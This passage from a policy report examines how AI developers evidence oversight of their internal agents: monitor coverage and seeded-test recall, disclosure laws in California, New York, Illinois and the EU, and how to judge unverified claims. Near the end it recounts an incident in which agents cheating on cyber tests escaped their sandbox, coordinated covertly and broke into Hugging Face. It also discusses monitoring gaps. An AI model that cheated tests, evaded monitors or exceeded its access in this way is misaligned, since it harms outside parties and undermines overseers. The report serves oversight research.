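> From 1 July to 30 September, Example AI's agents ran about 10 million sessions, and a monitor examined 99.0% of them. A session is one task given to an agent, including the work of any subagents. The total includes evaluations, training runs and about 20,000 sessions, estimated from computing records, that left no log. An outside testing firm wrote 500 seeded cases. Its staff knew how the monitor worked in general but had not read its instructions, and the monitor's engineers did not see the cases beforehand. Human reviewers did not know which sessions were tests. On real sessions, the monitor raised 12,000 flags. People reviewed 3,000 and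 confirmed 31 cases of misbehaviour, none of which caused damage outside the company. For high-access agents, the median time from action to human review was 40 minutes, but the slowest 5% of reviews took more than 14 hours to begin. Coverage of high-access agents fell to 85%, from 91% in the previous quarter, because the monitor cannot yet read one newly added system. The previous report wrongly gave the earlier figure as 93% because the company had counted some monitored sessions twice. [Redacted: name and description of the new system, about 150 words. An agent could use this to find unmonitored work. The regulator and the outside assessor have the full text, and the assessor agrees that it does not change the figures in this report. The company will review this redaction on 1 December.] Until the monitor can read this system, agents working there have no internet access. The chief risk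 officer, [name], confirms that the company has not left out any seeded-test results from this period. The outside assessor recalculated coverage from the logs and computing records but did not check the review times. The definitions have not changed since the last report. The next report is due on 15 January.

The disclosure would also include a table of results by level of access:

| What the agents can reach | Sessions | Examined by monitor | Seeded cases | Flagged by monitor | Confirmed by reviewers (95% confidence interval) |
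|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: model weights, training systems or monitoring code | 200,000 | 85% | 200 | 140 (70%) | 120, or 60% (53–67%) |
| Medium: production code or the open internet | 2,800,000 | 98% | 200 | 170 (85%) | 156, or 78% (72–83%) |
| Low: everything else | 7,000,000 | 99.8% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 80, or 80% (71–87%) |

The original claim was true, since the monitor examined 99% of sessions. But the 100,000 sessions it missed include 30,000 by high-access agents, which account for 30% of the unmonitored sessions and only 2% of all sessions. If misbehaviour by these agents resembles the seeded cases and is no more common in unmonitored sessions, the company catches about half of it:

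0.85 × 0.60 = 51%.

A reader of the original sentence could not have guessed this. The full version is about a page long, and apart from the seeded tests, most of it comes from records that a company running a monitor should already have.

### Objections to a standard

Measures of AI oversight are immature, so a standard written now could commit companies to poor ones. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so quickly. She proposes that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the European rules for general-purpose AI, maintain a public list of the points at which developers must make judgement calls. Developers would disclose and explain their choice at each point, but the regulator would not tell them what to choose.

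She gives an example from the tests of GPT-6 Astra's dangerous capabilities, in which OpenAI counted refusals as successes on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. This was cautious, but the system card didn't identify it as a choice rather than a technical necessity. Developers make similar choices in seeded tests, such as whether to count an attack as "caught" if the monitor flagged it two days late.

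Disclosing these choices would help readers interpret a single company's results, but it wouldn't make results comparable across companies. A standard should probably fix the definitions of coverage and review times now, since companies can calculate both from their logs. For recall, it should probably require a full account of the method but leave the choice of method open. If a better test is developed, the developer could run the old and new tests together for one period so that readers can still follow the trend. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM in a similar way and call the current edition version 1.

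A more serious worry is that a standard would reward paperwork, since companies could become very good at filling in reports without improving their monitors. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, an assessor can ask whether someone independent checked the test's answers, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. Concrete questions make empty responses easier to spot, but they don't improve a bad test.

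Adding up points can also hide serious omissions. On a checklist of 28 equally weighted items, a company could leave out its sample size and still score 96%, even though its recall figure would be almost impossible to interpret. A standard for oversight evidence should therefore make a few items compulsory. It shouldn't count a percentage as disclosed without its denominator, or a recall figure without the number of tests.

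IAPS acknowledges that reports can't replace technical safeguards, and that their value depends on whether regulators can assess them. To limit the workload, it would make the depth of each report proportional to the change in risk, so an uneventful quarter would need little more than updated figures. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the costs, but expect most of them to come at the start, when a company has to make an inventory of its internally deployed models. The inventory has some value of its own, because a company without one would find it hard to calculate coverage.

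The companies that would gain most from lenient rules may end up writing them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect.

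If large developers drafted the standard, they could favour requirements that they already meet and smaller companies can't afford, and leave out the metrics on which they do badly. STREAM offers an alternative. Its authors work mainly at research and evaluation organisations, and they consulted AI companies without letting them do the drafting. A standard for oversight evidence could follow the same process and adjust its requirements to what a company's agents can do. A small company whose agents can't reach anything dangerous would then have little to report.

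## What the law already makes developers disclose

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to publish a monitor's recall. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a general account of how they manage the risks of internal use, and to confidentially send state officials regular summaries of their risk assessments. The European Union gives its regulator stronger powers to demand evidence, but that evidence does not have to be made public.

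The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
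| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | large frontier developers | large frontier developers with models built, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | large frontier developers | providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market |
| What the public gets on internal use | a framework | a detailed framework | a framework and a redacted audit report | nothing specific; some summaries under a voluntary code |
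| What officials get | risk summaries, normally every three months | risk summaries, normally every three months | risk summaries, normally every three months | risk documentation, and more on request |
| Grounds for redaction | trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | same as California | same as California | under the code, commercial sensitivity and protecting safeguards |
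| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Must a developer publish recall? | no | no, but the regulator could add this | no | no |

### California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, lists ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must address. The last is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack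 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A developer could probably meet the requirement on internal use by writing that monitors review its agents' activity and staff investigate the alerts. This would claim only that a policy exists, which is the lowest of the five levels. The act doesn't require developers to report how much activity the monitors examine or how much misbehaviour they catch.

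Results are more likely to appear in the summaries the company sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the company only has to summarise assessments it has made, so if it has never measured recall, it has no recall figure to include. It can also choose another reasonable schedule instead of sending the summaries every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to obtain them.

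California nearly made this information public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) shows that the August 2025 version of the bill still had a provision on publishing internal-use assessments. Amendments moved these assessments to the confidential channel and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later bill analysis from the California Legislature.

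Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. But the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company could use a model in-house for a year without having to publish a report on it.

Developers must tell the state within 15 days of discovering that a model has deceived them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company with a poor monitor may file fewer reports than a company with a good one, because it detects fewer incidents. From 2027, the state will produce an annual report on these incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

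When a developer redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years, so investigators can check the redactions later. But the developer doesn't have to say whether anyone outside the company has seen the removed material, or whether that material weakens the published conclusion.

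*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safeguards while giving government the means to verify what they say. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law has no such requirement.

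Two other California bills, in their 2025 versions, dealt with who checks AI companies. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Both might have made outside checks more credible, but neither would have required developers to publish a monitor's recall.

### New York

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Where the two laws still differ, New York's mostly requires more disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text, requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.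 A company needs the state's agreement to set a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

The most important difference is in the section on rulemaking. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to propose that developers publish coverage and seeded-test results. New York could therefore make recall public without passing another law, although the office has no duty to use this power.

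The amendments also removed two useful provisions. According to the National Law Review, an earlier text prohibited misleading omissions, as well as false statements, in documents produced under the act. It also made a critical failure of technical or administrative controls a reportable incident, which might have included a monitor that stopped working. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to the levels shown in the table.

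### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so they may see less than the auditor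 did.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the company promised in its framework that monitors would catch at least 80% of seeded tests involving agents with access to model weights, the auditor would have to check whether they did. But if the company promised only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor could find it compliant without learning the monitors' recall.

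The auditor must also write a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. A determined auditor could examine seeded-test results as part of this assessment, but the act doesn't list any metrics it must include. The act calls for auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may not help them much in judging an AI monitor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment of AI systems as an open technical and policy challenge.

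### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The rules apply to models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only in-house.

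Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken a safeguard. Martino Lena objects that the Code lets providers decide which information is relevant, so they can comply while disclosing little.

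Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. The power to demand documents is the most useful for oversight metrics, because the AI Office could ask for a company's seeded-test results if it needed them to assess compliance.

A company that gave the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information could face the fine shown in the table. Because the rule covers incomplete information, it is harder to avoid than a ban on false statements. A company asked for all its test results couldn't safely send only the good ones. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a recall figure it obtained might never become public.

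### The federal government

Federal arrangements in the United States are mostly voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order under which developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the order doesn't require the government to tell the public how it assesses the models. She accepts that some test methods should be secret, but adds that export controls have long combined published thresholds with classified methods. The review covers models awaiting release, not a developer's oversight of its own agents.

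Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that never publishes its monitor's recall breaks no law. But a company that falsely claimed an auditor had confirmed its controls against catastrophic risk could violate California's ban on false statements, even though the audit itself was voluntary.

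Bills in Congress, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act, could oblige developers to disclose information, but only if they become law. De Mooy reports that the first would introduce transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing. A federal law wouldn't necessarily increase disclosure. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal requirement could replace a stronger state one.

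### How a ban on misleading statements can reduce disclosure

All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can comply by making sure a claim is accurate or by not making it.

Suppose 100 companies are considering whether to announce that their monitors catch at least 90% of seeded tests. This is true of 60 companies and false of 40. Each would gain $200,000 from the announcement and pay $1 million if a court found it misleading. A company will make the claim only if it thinks the probability of a penalty, p, is low enough:

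p × $1,000,000 < $200,000, so p < 20%.

Without a ban, all 100 companies make the claim, and 60 of the claims are true. With a ban, the 40 companies whose claims are false stay silent because they expect a 50% chance of a penalty. Of the 60 whose claims are true, the 30 with good records expect a 5% chance of a penalty and still make the claim. The 30 with poor records expect a 25% chance and stay silent. Every claim readers now see is true, but 30 of the 70 silent companies have monitors as good as they would have claimed.

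The good-faith exception should reduce this effect, especially for a company that makes a narrow claim and keeps the evidence for it.

The state laws also encourage companies to be vague, because they penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises 99% coverage risks a penalty if coverage falls to 97%, but hardly any figure would clearly break a promise of monitoring "proportionate to risk". New York's requirement for detail may limit this vagueness, depending on how strictly the state enforces it.

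The state AI laws mention only false or misleading statements, so it is also unclear when leaving something out makes a statement misleading. Other New York laws are more explicit about omissions. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-A*, published by Public.Law, requires courts judging an advertisement to consider material facts it fails to reveal. A franchise law published by the New York State Senate prohibits omitting a material fact if the omission would make a statement misleading.

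Example AI, the invented company in the previous section, monitored 99% of all sessions but only 85% of those by its highest-access agents. A state attorney general could argue that publishing only the first figure misled people about how well the company managed catastrophic risk. If a court agreed, the company could either add the 85% figure or withdraw the 99% figure, because the law requires neither.

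The American fines are probably too small to have much effect by themselves. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine a company with revenue of €20 billion up to €600 million. In the United States, companies may worry more about their reputations and lawsuits from investors than about the fines.

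If the law required every large developer to publish coverage and seeded-test results by level of access, developers could no longer choose to say nothing. The ban on misleading statements would then make those figures more reliable without giving developers a reason to withhold them.

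## Judging an unverified claim from public evidence

Because the law rarely makes developers publish evidence about their oversight, readers usually have to judge a claim without seeing the records behind it. They can seldom establish whether it is true, but they can work out how far to believe it by asking eight questions:

1. What exactly is the company claiming, about which agents and over what period?
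2. Which of the five levels does the claim reach?
3. What would outsiders see if it were false?
4. Is it specific enough for someone to prove it wrong?
5. Do the company's other documents agree with it?
6. What does the speaker gain if people believe it?
7. What would the speaker lose if someone showed that it was false?
8. How did the speaker's earlier claims turn out?

### The questions applied to one claim

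Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that most high-risk internal use takes place on monitored platforms. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%. Anthropic decides which uses are high-risk, and a platform can have a monitor that doesn't examine every session. So the claim is only that more than half of the internal use Anthropic considers high-risk happens on platforms with some monitoring. This is a claim at the second level, that a measure is in place, and it doesn't cover how much the monitors catch.

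If the true share were only 40%, the public probably wouldn't notice. Agents on unmonitored platforms would set off no alerts, so the company might even report fewer incidents. The lack of public evidence against the claim is therefore only weak support for it. METR, which reviewed the risk report, had a better chance of noticing an error.

The claim is also hard to disprove, because someone would have to count all of Anthropic's high-risk use. OpenAI took a greater risk when it said it monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, since a single unmonitored evaluation would prove it wrong. Vague wording is common in developers' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 of these policies against 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe"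 or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so readers learn very little when a company says it has stayed within one.

Anthropic's claim is consistent with the monitoring gaps that METR found in March, because "most" leaves room for them. Consistency is only mild support, since the same staff may write all of a company's documents, and a contradiction is more informative. OpenAI's claim about "every" evaluation and its statement that it monitors frontier models in "most" deployment settings can both be true, despite the apparent conflict, if the gaps are in ordinary internal use and not in evaluations. A careful reader would want OpenAI to confirm this.

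Anthropic has an interest in reassuring people, particularly while it prepares to sell shares. It would lose little in fines if the claim were false, but METR's review made it more likely that someone would find out, and the damage to its reputation could be much greater than a fine.

The record of past claims is harder to use. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes a Future of Life Institute finding that several developers, including Anthropic, had gradually reversed earlier bans on military use of their technology. The reversals are a reason to be wary of promises about future conduct. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's honesty on present facts, because a company can abandon a policy without having lied about it. Earlier figures that outsiders later checked would be a better guide, but very few exist.

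Anthropic's claim is probably true, but it supports very few conclusions. Readers are more likely to misread "most" as "nearly all" than to be misled by a false statement.

Critics' claims need the same treatment. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Through their contacts, they probably know more than most outsiders, and they could damage useful relationships by speaking out. But "many times" doesn't identify a company, a safeguard or a date. The warning is a good reason to doubt a blanket assurance that safeguards are always on, but it gives little reason to doubt a specific figure such as OpenAI's 99.9%.

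### How much a claim or a review should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone's belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if oversight is strong ÷ chance of this evidence if oversight is weak).

Suppose 100 companies have strong oversight and 100 have weak oversight. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these companies should start at even odds that its oversight is strong.

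Suppose that 100 companies have strong oversight and 100 have weak oversight, and that 90 of the strong ones and 60 of the weak ones would claim to have strong oversight. Of the 150 companies making the claim, 90 are strong, so the claim raises the probability that a company is strong from 50% to 60%. The increase isn't larger because most weak companies would make the same claim.

An independent assessor then reviews all the companies and gives a favourable review to 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones. Among the companies that made the claim, 72 strong ones and 12 weak ones receive a favourable review, so the probability that a company with both the claim and a favourable review is strong rises to 86%.

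Now suppose companies can limit what the assessor publishes. Some weak companies with unfavourable reviews release only the better parts, so 50% of weak companies end up with a review that looks favourable. The probability is then only 71%.

| What the reader knows | Strong companies left | Weak companies left | Probability that oversight is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 50% |
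| The company claims strong oversight | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| It also has a favourable review | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| It has a favourable review, but companies can limit publication | 72 | 30 | 71% |

A reader might see the same favourable review in either of the last two rows. The rows differ in what would have happened to an unfavourable review, so readers should find out whether the assessor was free to publish one. The limits on the assessor would probably help a few strong companies too, by hiding unfairly harsh reviews. If companies could make the same proportion of unfavourable reviews look favourable in both groups, the result would be 72% instead of 71%.

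Companies with weak oversight can also get good reviews because the assessor missed something. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers testing a model before release often share a single connection with usage limits, and they run out of capacity before they can do large or thorough tests. A rushed review of a company's monitoring would have the same weakness. NPR adds that outside evaluators work without uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to judge borderline cases leniently.

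The starting probability matters as much as the evidence, so two readers who agree about every piece of evidence can still disagree about the company. If only one company in five had strong oversight, the claim would raise the probability to 27%, and the favourable review would raise it to 60%, or to just 38% if there were limits on publication.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor learned something independently. An assessor who relied mostly on the company's own documents would partly be repeating its claim, and one who relied only on them would leave the probability at 60%. The review must also be about oversight, so METR's agreement in October that Anthropic's risk was low doesn't count as a favourable review here.

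### Why an admission usually counts for more than reassurance

Almost any company wants people to think its oversight is strong, but hardly any has a reason to invent a weakness. Suppose 30% of companies with a particular monitoring gap would admit it, while 1% of companies without the gap would report one by mistake. An admission is then 30 times as likely if the gap is real, which raises a reader's estimate that the gap exists from 50% to 97%. In the earlier example, a company with strong oversight was only 1.5 times as likely to claim strong oversight as a company with weak oversight.

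American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. But when the person who made the statement can't testify, courts may admit it if it was so damaging to that person's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

OpenAI admitted that it didn't know its coding monitor's miss rate on real traffic, and Anthropic admitted that it had not extensively tested its later review steps. Both admissions are specific, and either could put off a customer or attract a regulator's attention, so readers can take them more or less at face value.

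However, an admission is evidence of the weakness it describes, not of poor oversight in general. A company has to look for a gap before it can admit to one, and a competitor that has never looked may have the same gap and others. It would be a mistake to treat the more candid company as the worse one.

Some admissions do the speaker little harm or even help. In September 2026, leaders of AI companies warned that their own systems could endanger humanity, and ABC News asked what they had to gain in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). One possible answer is that a warning about a product's dangers also advertises its power. Another is that safety rules that are expensive to follow could slow down Chinese competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American developers are giving these warnings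 just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their advantage.

A company may also admit to a risk because its lawyers advise it to. The existential-risk warning in Anthropic's prospectus protects the company, because investors who later lost money would find it harder to argue that they weren't warned. A company also loses little by admitting something a journalist is about to publish, or a small fault it has already fixed.

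One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the statement would hurt the company making it more than its competitors. "AI could endanger humanity" would not, since it applies to every developer and makes the speaker look responsible. A company that reports "Our monitor missed 30 of 100 seeded attacks" looks worse than competitors that have published nothing.

A self-serving warning can still be true. The speaker's interest is a reason to give the statement less weight as evidence, but readers have to judge the danger itself on other grounds. People who play down the danger have interests too. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, called such fears a distraction.

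A company's proposals can help show how seriously it takes its own warnings. Tom's Hardware finds it ironic that Anthropic warns of existential risk but has proposed a safety bill that applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. A company that sincerely fears catastrophe could still propose a high threshold, but a law with that threshold might do little about the smaller oversight failures that could precede a catastrophe.

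### Two sets of grades

Few readers have time to ask eight questions about every claim, but several organisations do some of this checking and publish grades. In August 2026, Guidelight, which also publishes standards in this field, scored five developers from 0 to 5 on six practices. Two independent scorers judged public evidence available up to 18 August, and the companies had a chance to comment. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first with 2.50, half the maximum.

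The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies and a much wider range of subjects. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

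Anthropic also came first in this index, with a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. It scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, just below the 2.7 that a B− is usually worth in the United States. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic highest in five domains and OpenAI highest in risk assessment, where it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with various external testers.

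| Developer | Guidelight score, August 2026 (0 to 5) | Future of Life Institute result, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 2.66, first of nine |
| OpenAI | 2.50 | 2.28, second |
| Google | 1.50 | 2.01, third |
| xAI | 0.83 | F, seventh |
| Meta | 0.67 | fourth |

Only the rankings can be compared across the two columns, not the numbers. Both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta and xAI but disagree about which of those two is better. The Future of Life Institute ranks Meta higher, having moved it up from sixth place and xAI down from fourth, while Guidelight scored xAI slightly higher.

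This disagreement probably means little. Guidelight's scores are consistent with averaging six whole-number marks, with totals of 15, 15, 9, 5 and 4 out of 30. If Guidelight calculated them that way, one point on one practice separates xAI and Meta, and a slightly stricter reading of one document could have reversed their order. Anthropic and OpenAI could also have reached the same total with different strengths.

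The agreement about the top three deserves some caution too, because both organisations relied heavily on public evidence and must have read many of the same documents. In the earlier example, a second favourable review would raise the probability of strong oversight from 86% to 96% if it used entirely separate evidence, but would leave it at 86% if it reread the same documents and was bound to reach the same verdict.

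### Whether the grades measure disclosure or safety

One objection to these grades is that they reward companies for publishing, not for being safe. Suppose one developer's monitor catches 80% of seeded tests, but the developer keeps this secret. Another developer's monitor catches 40%, and that developer publishes a full account. A grader limited to public evidence would probably score the second developer higher.

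The Future of Life Institute's results partly support the objection. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer its survey, and the last three were the only companies to receive an F. Reviewers may have marked these companies down because they had less information about them, or companies with weak practices may have had less to report and less reason to reply. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and readers can't tell from the grades how much each contributed.

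The index's grades also reflected the quality of companies' safety work, not just whether they disclosed it. The reviewers credited companies' published work on loss of control and on monitoring models' reasoning, yet existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry. NDTV reports that the institute judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". The institute also criticised Anthropic, its highest-ranked company, for its military work.

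Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) openly measures disclosure. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers had to prepare reports for six others, including Anthropic. Anthropic's place at the top of the Future of Life Institute's grades would therefore be surprising if those grades simply rewarded cooperation with graders.

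The objection is strongest against the study of 12 safety policies, which graded companies' written commitments. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company can do more or less than it promises, so these scores are evidence about the first level of claim, that a policy exists. They are still useful at that level because outsiders can't hold a company to a safeguard it never promised. The policies were especially weak on measures against loss of control, where they typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

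Mistral made a different objection, that the Future of Life Institute's framework doesn't suit its approach. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify, so it can't control them afterwards as a company running its own service can. That may be a fair complaint about indicators that concern released models, but it is a weak one about internal deployment, since a developer can monitor its own agents in the same way whether or not it later releases the model. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says the institute contacted Mistral about the survey many times and got no response.

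A high grade is therefore easier to interpret than a low one. A company must usually publish evidence of a practice to score well on it, whereas a low score could mean that the practice is missing, poor or unpublished. Even a high grade doesn't show that oversight works, because companies have published so few test results for graders to examine. eWeek cautions that the index doesn't certify how safely a model performs in use and treats it as a guide to how well a supplier governs itself.

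### The graders' own interests

The Future of Life Institute describes its index as impartial, but also says it wants to create "reputational pressure" for higher standards. It campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its case looks stronger when the whole industry gets poor marks. This is a reason to trust its rankings somewhat more than its absolute grades, because general strictness would lower every company's mark without changing the order. Outside reviewers should limit the problem, although the institute still chooses the reviewers and the indicators.

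The American Bazaar notes that Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years. Musk later founded xAI, which competes with most of the other companies in the index. xAI received an F, so it is hard to argue that the connection got it a favourable grade.

Guidelight has a less obvious interest, because an organisation that writes standards benefits when companies adopt them. It may give the most weight to practices that its own standards emphasise, so a developer with good but unusual methods could lose marks. Readers can check for this by looking at the scores for individual practices and deciding which matter for the claim they are judging.

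Both organisations see far less than many assessors who work inside the companies, but unlike those assessors, they don't need a developer's permission to publish a bad grade.

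## What incidents and insiders reveal about internal claims

Graders who rely on public evidence rarely learn anything a company would prefer to keep private. Incidents and employees can reveal more. An incident tests a company's earlier claims about its oversight, and unlike a seeded test, the company doesn't choose when it happens or how hard it is. To read the result, an outsider needs to know:

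- what the company had claimed
- whether the claim covered the activity in which the incident happened
- who noticed first
- how long detection and disclosure took
- what the company changed afterwards.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents looking for ways to cheat on the tests escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release,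 and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity and some of the agents' messages to each other. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation but decide they don't need to stop it. |
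| 5 July | After an internal system fails, staff discover that agents had taken control of it. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert about agents' activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
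| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The incident disproved the assumption that the test environment was isolated, but not OpenAI's March coverage figure, which was only about coding.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had already reported it to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, and staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating it. The two companies might have made the connection anyway, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI system.

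OpenAI took much longer to detect the attack than to disclose it. The alert came on 19 July, about eight days after the first break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. By then, eight weeks had passed since agents first reached the internet without permission.

Detection failures only partly explain the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The people who received the 27 June alert let the evaluation continue, and evaluations resumed two days after staff found the damage of 5 July. OpenAI's replay of the incident therefore can't prove that its new monitors would have prevented the breach, because whoever received their alerts might not have stopped the agents.

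OpenAI has since extended monitoring to training and evaluations, and the most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour. It is also building a tool to halt evaluations across the company and deciding who has the authority to use such measures. These changes address the right problems, though the September training-run incident suggests the response was still slow.

OpenAI also revised its public account, for example adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections aren't a failure if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew and when, which a silent change would have hidden.

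### What METR could not examine

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two days but invited them back after they raised questions about the data. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the agents' identity, instructions, actions and reasoning. The following matters were out of scope:

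- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had compromised systems
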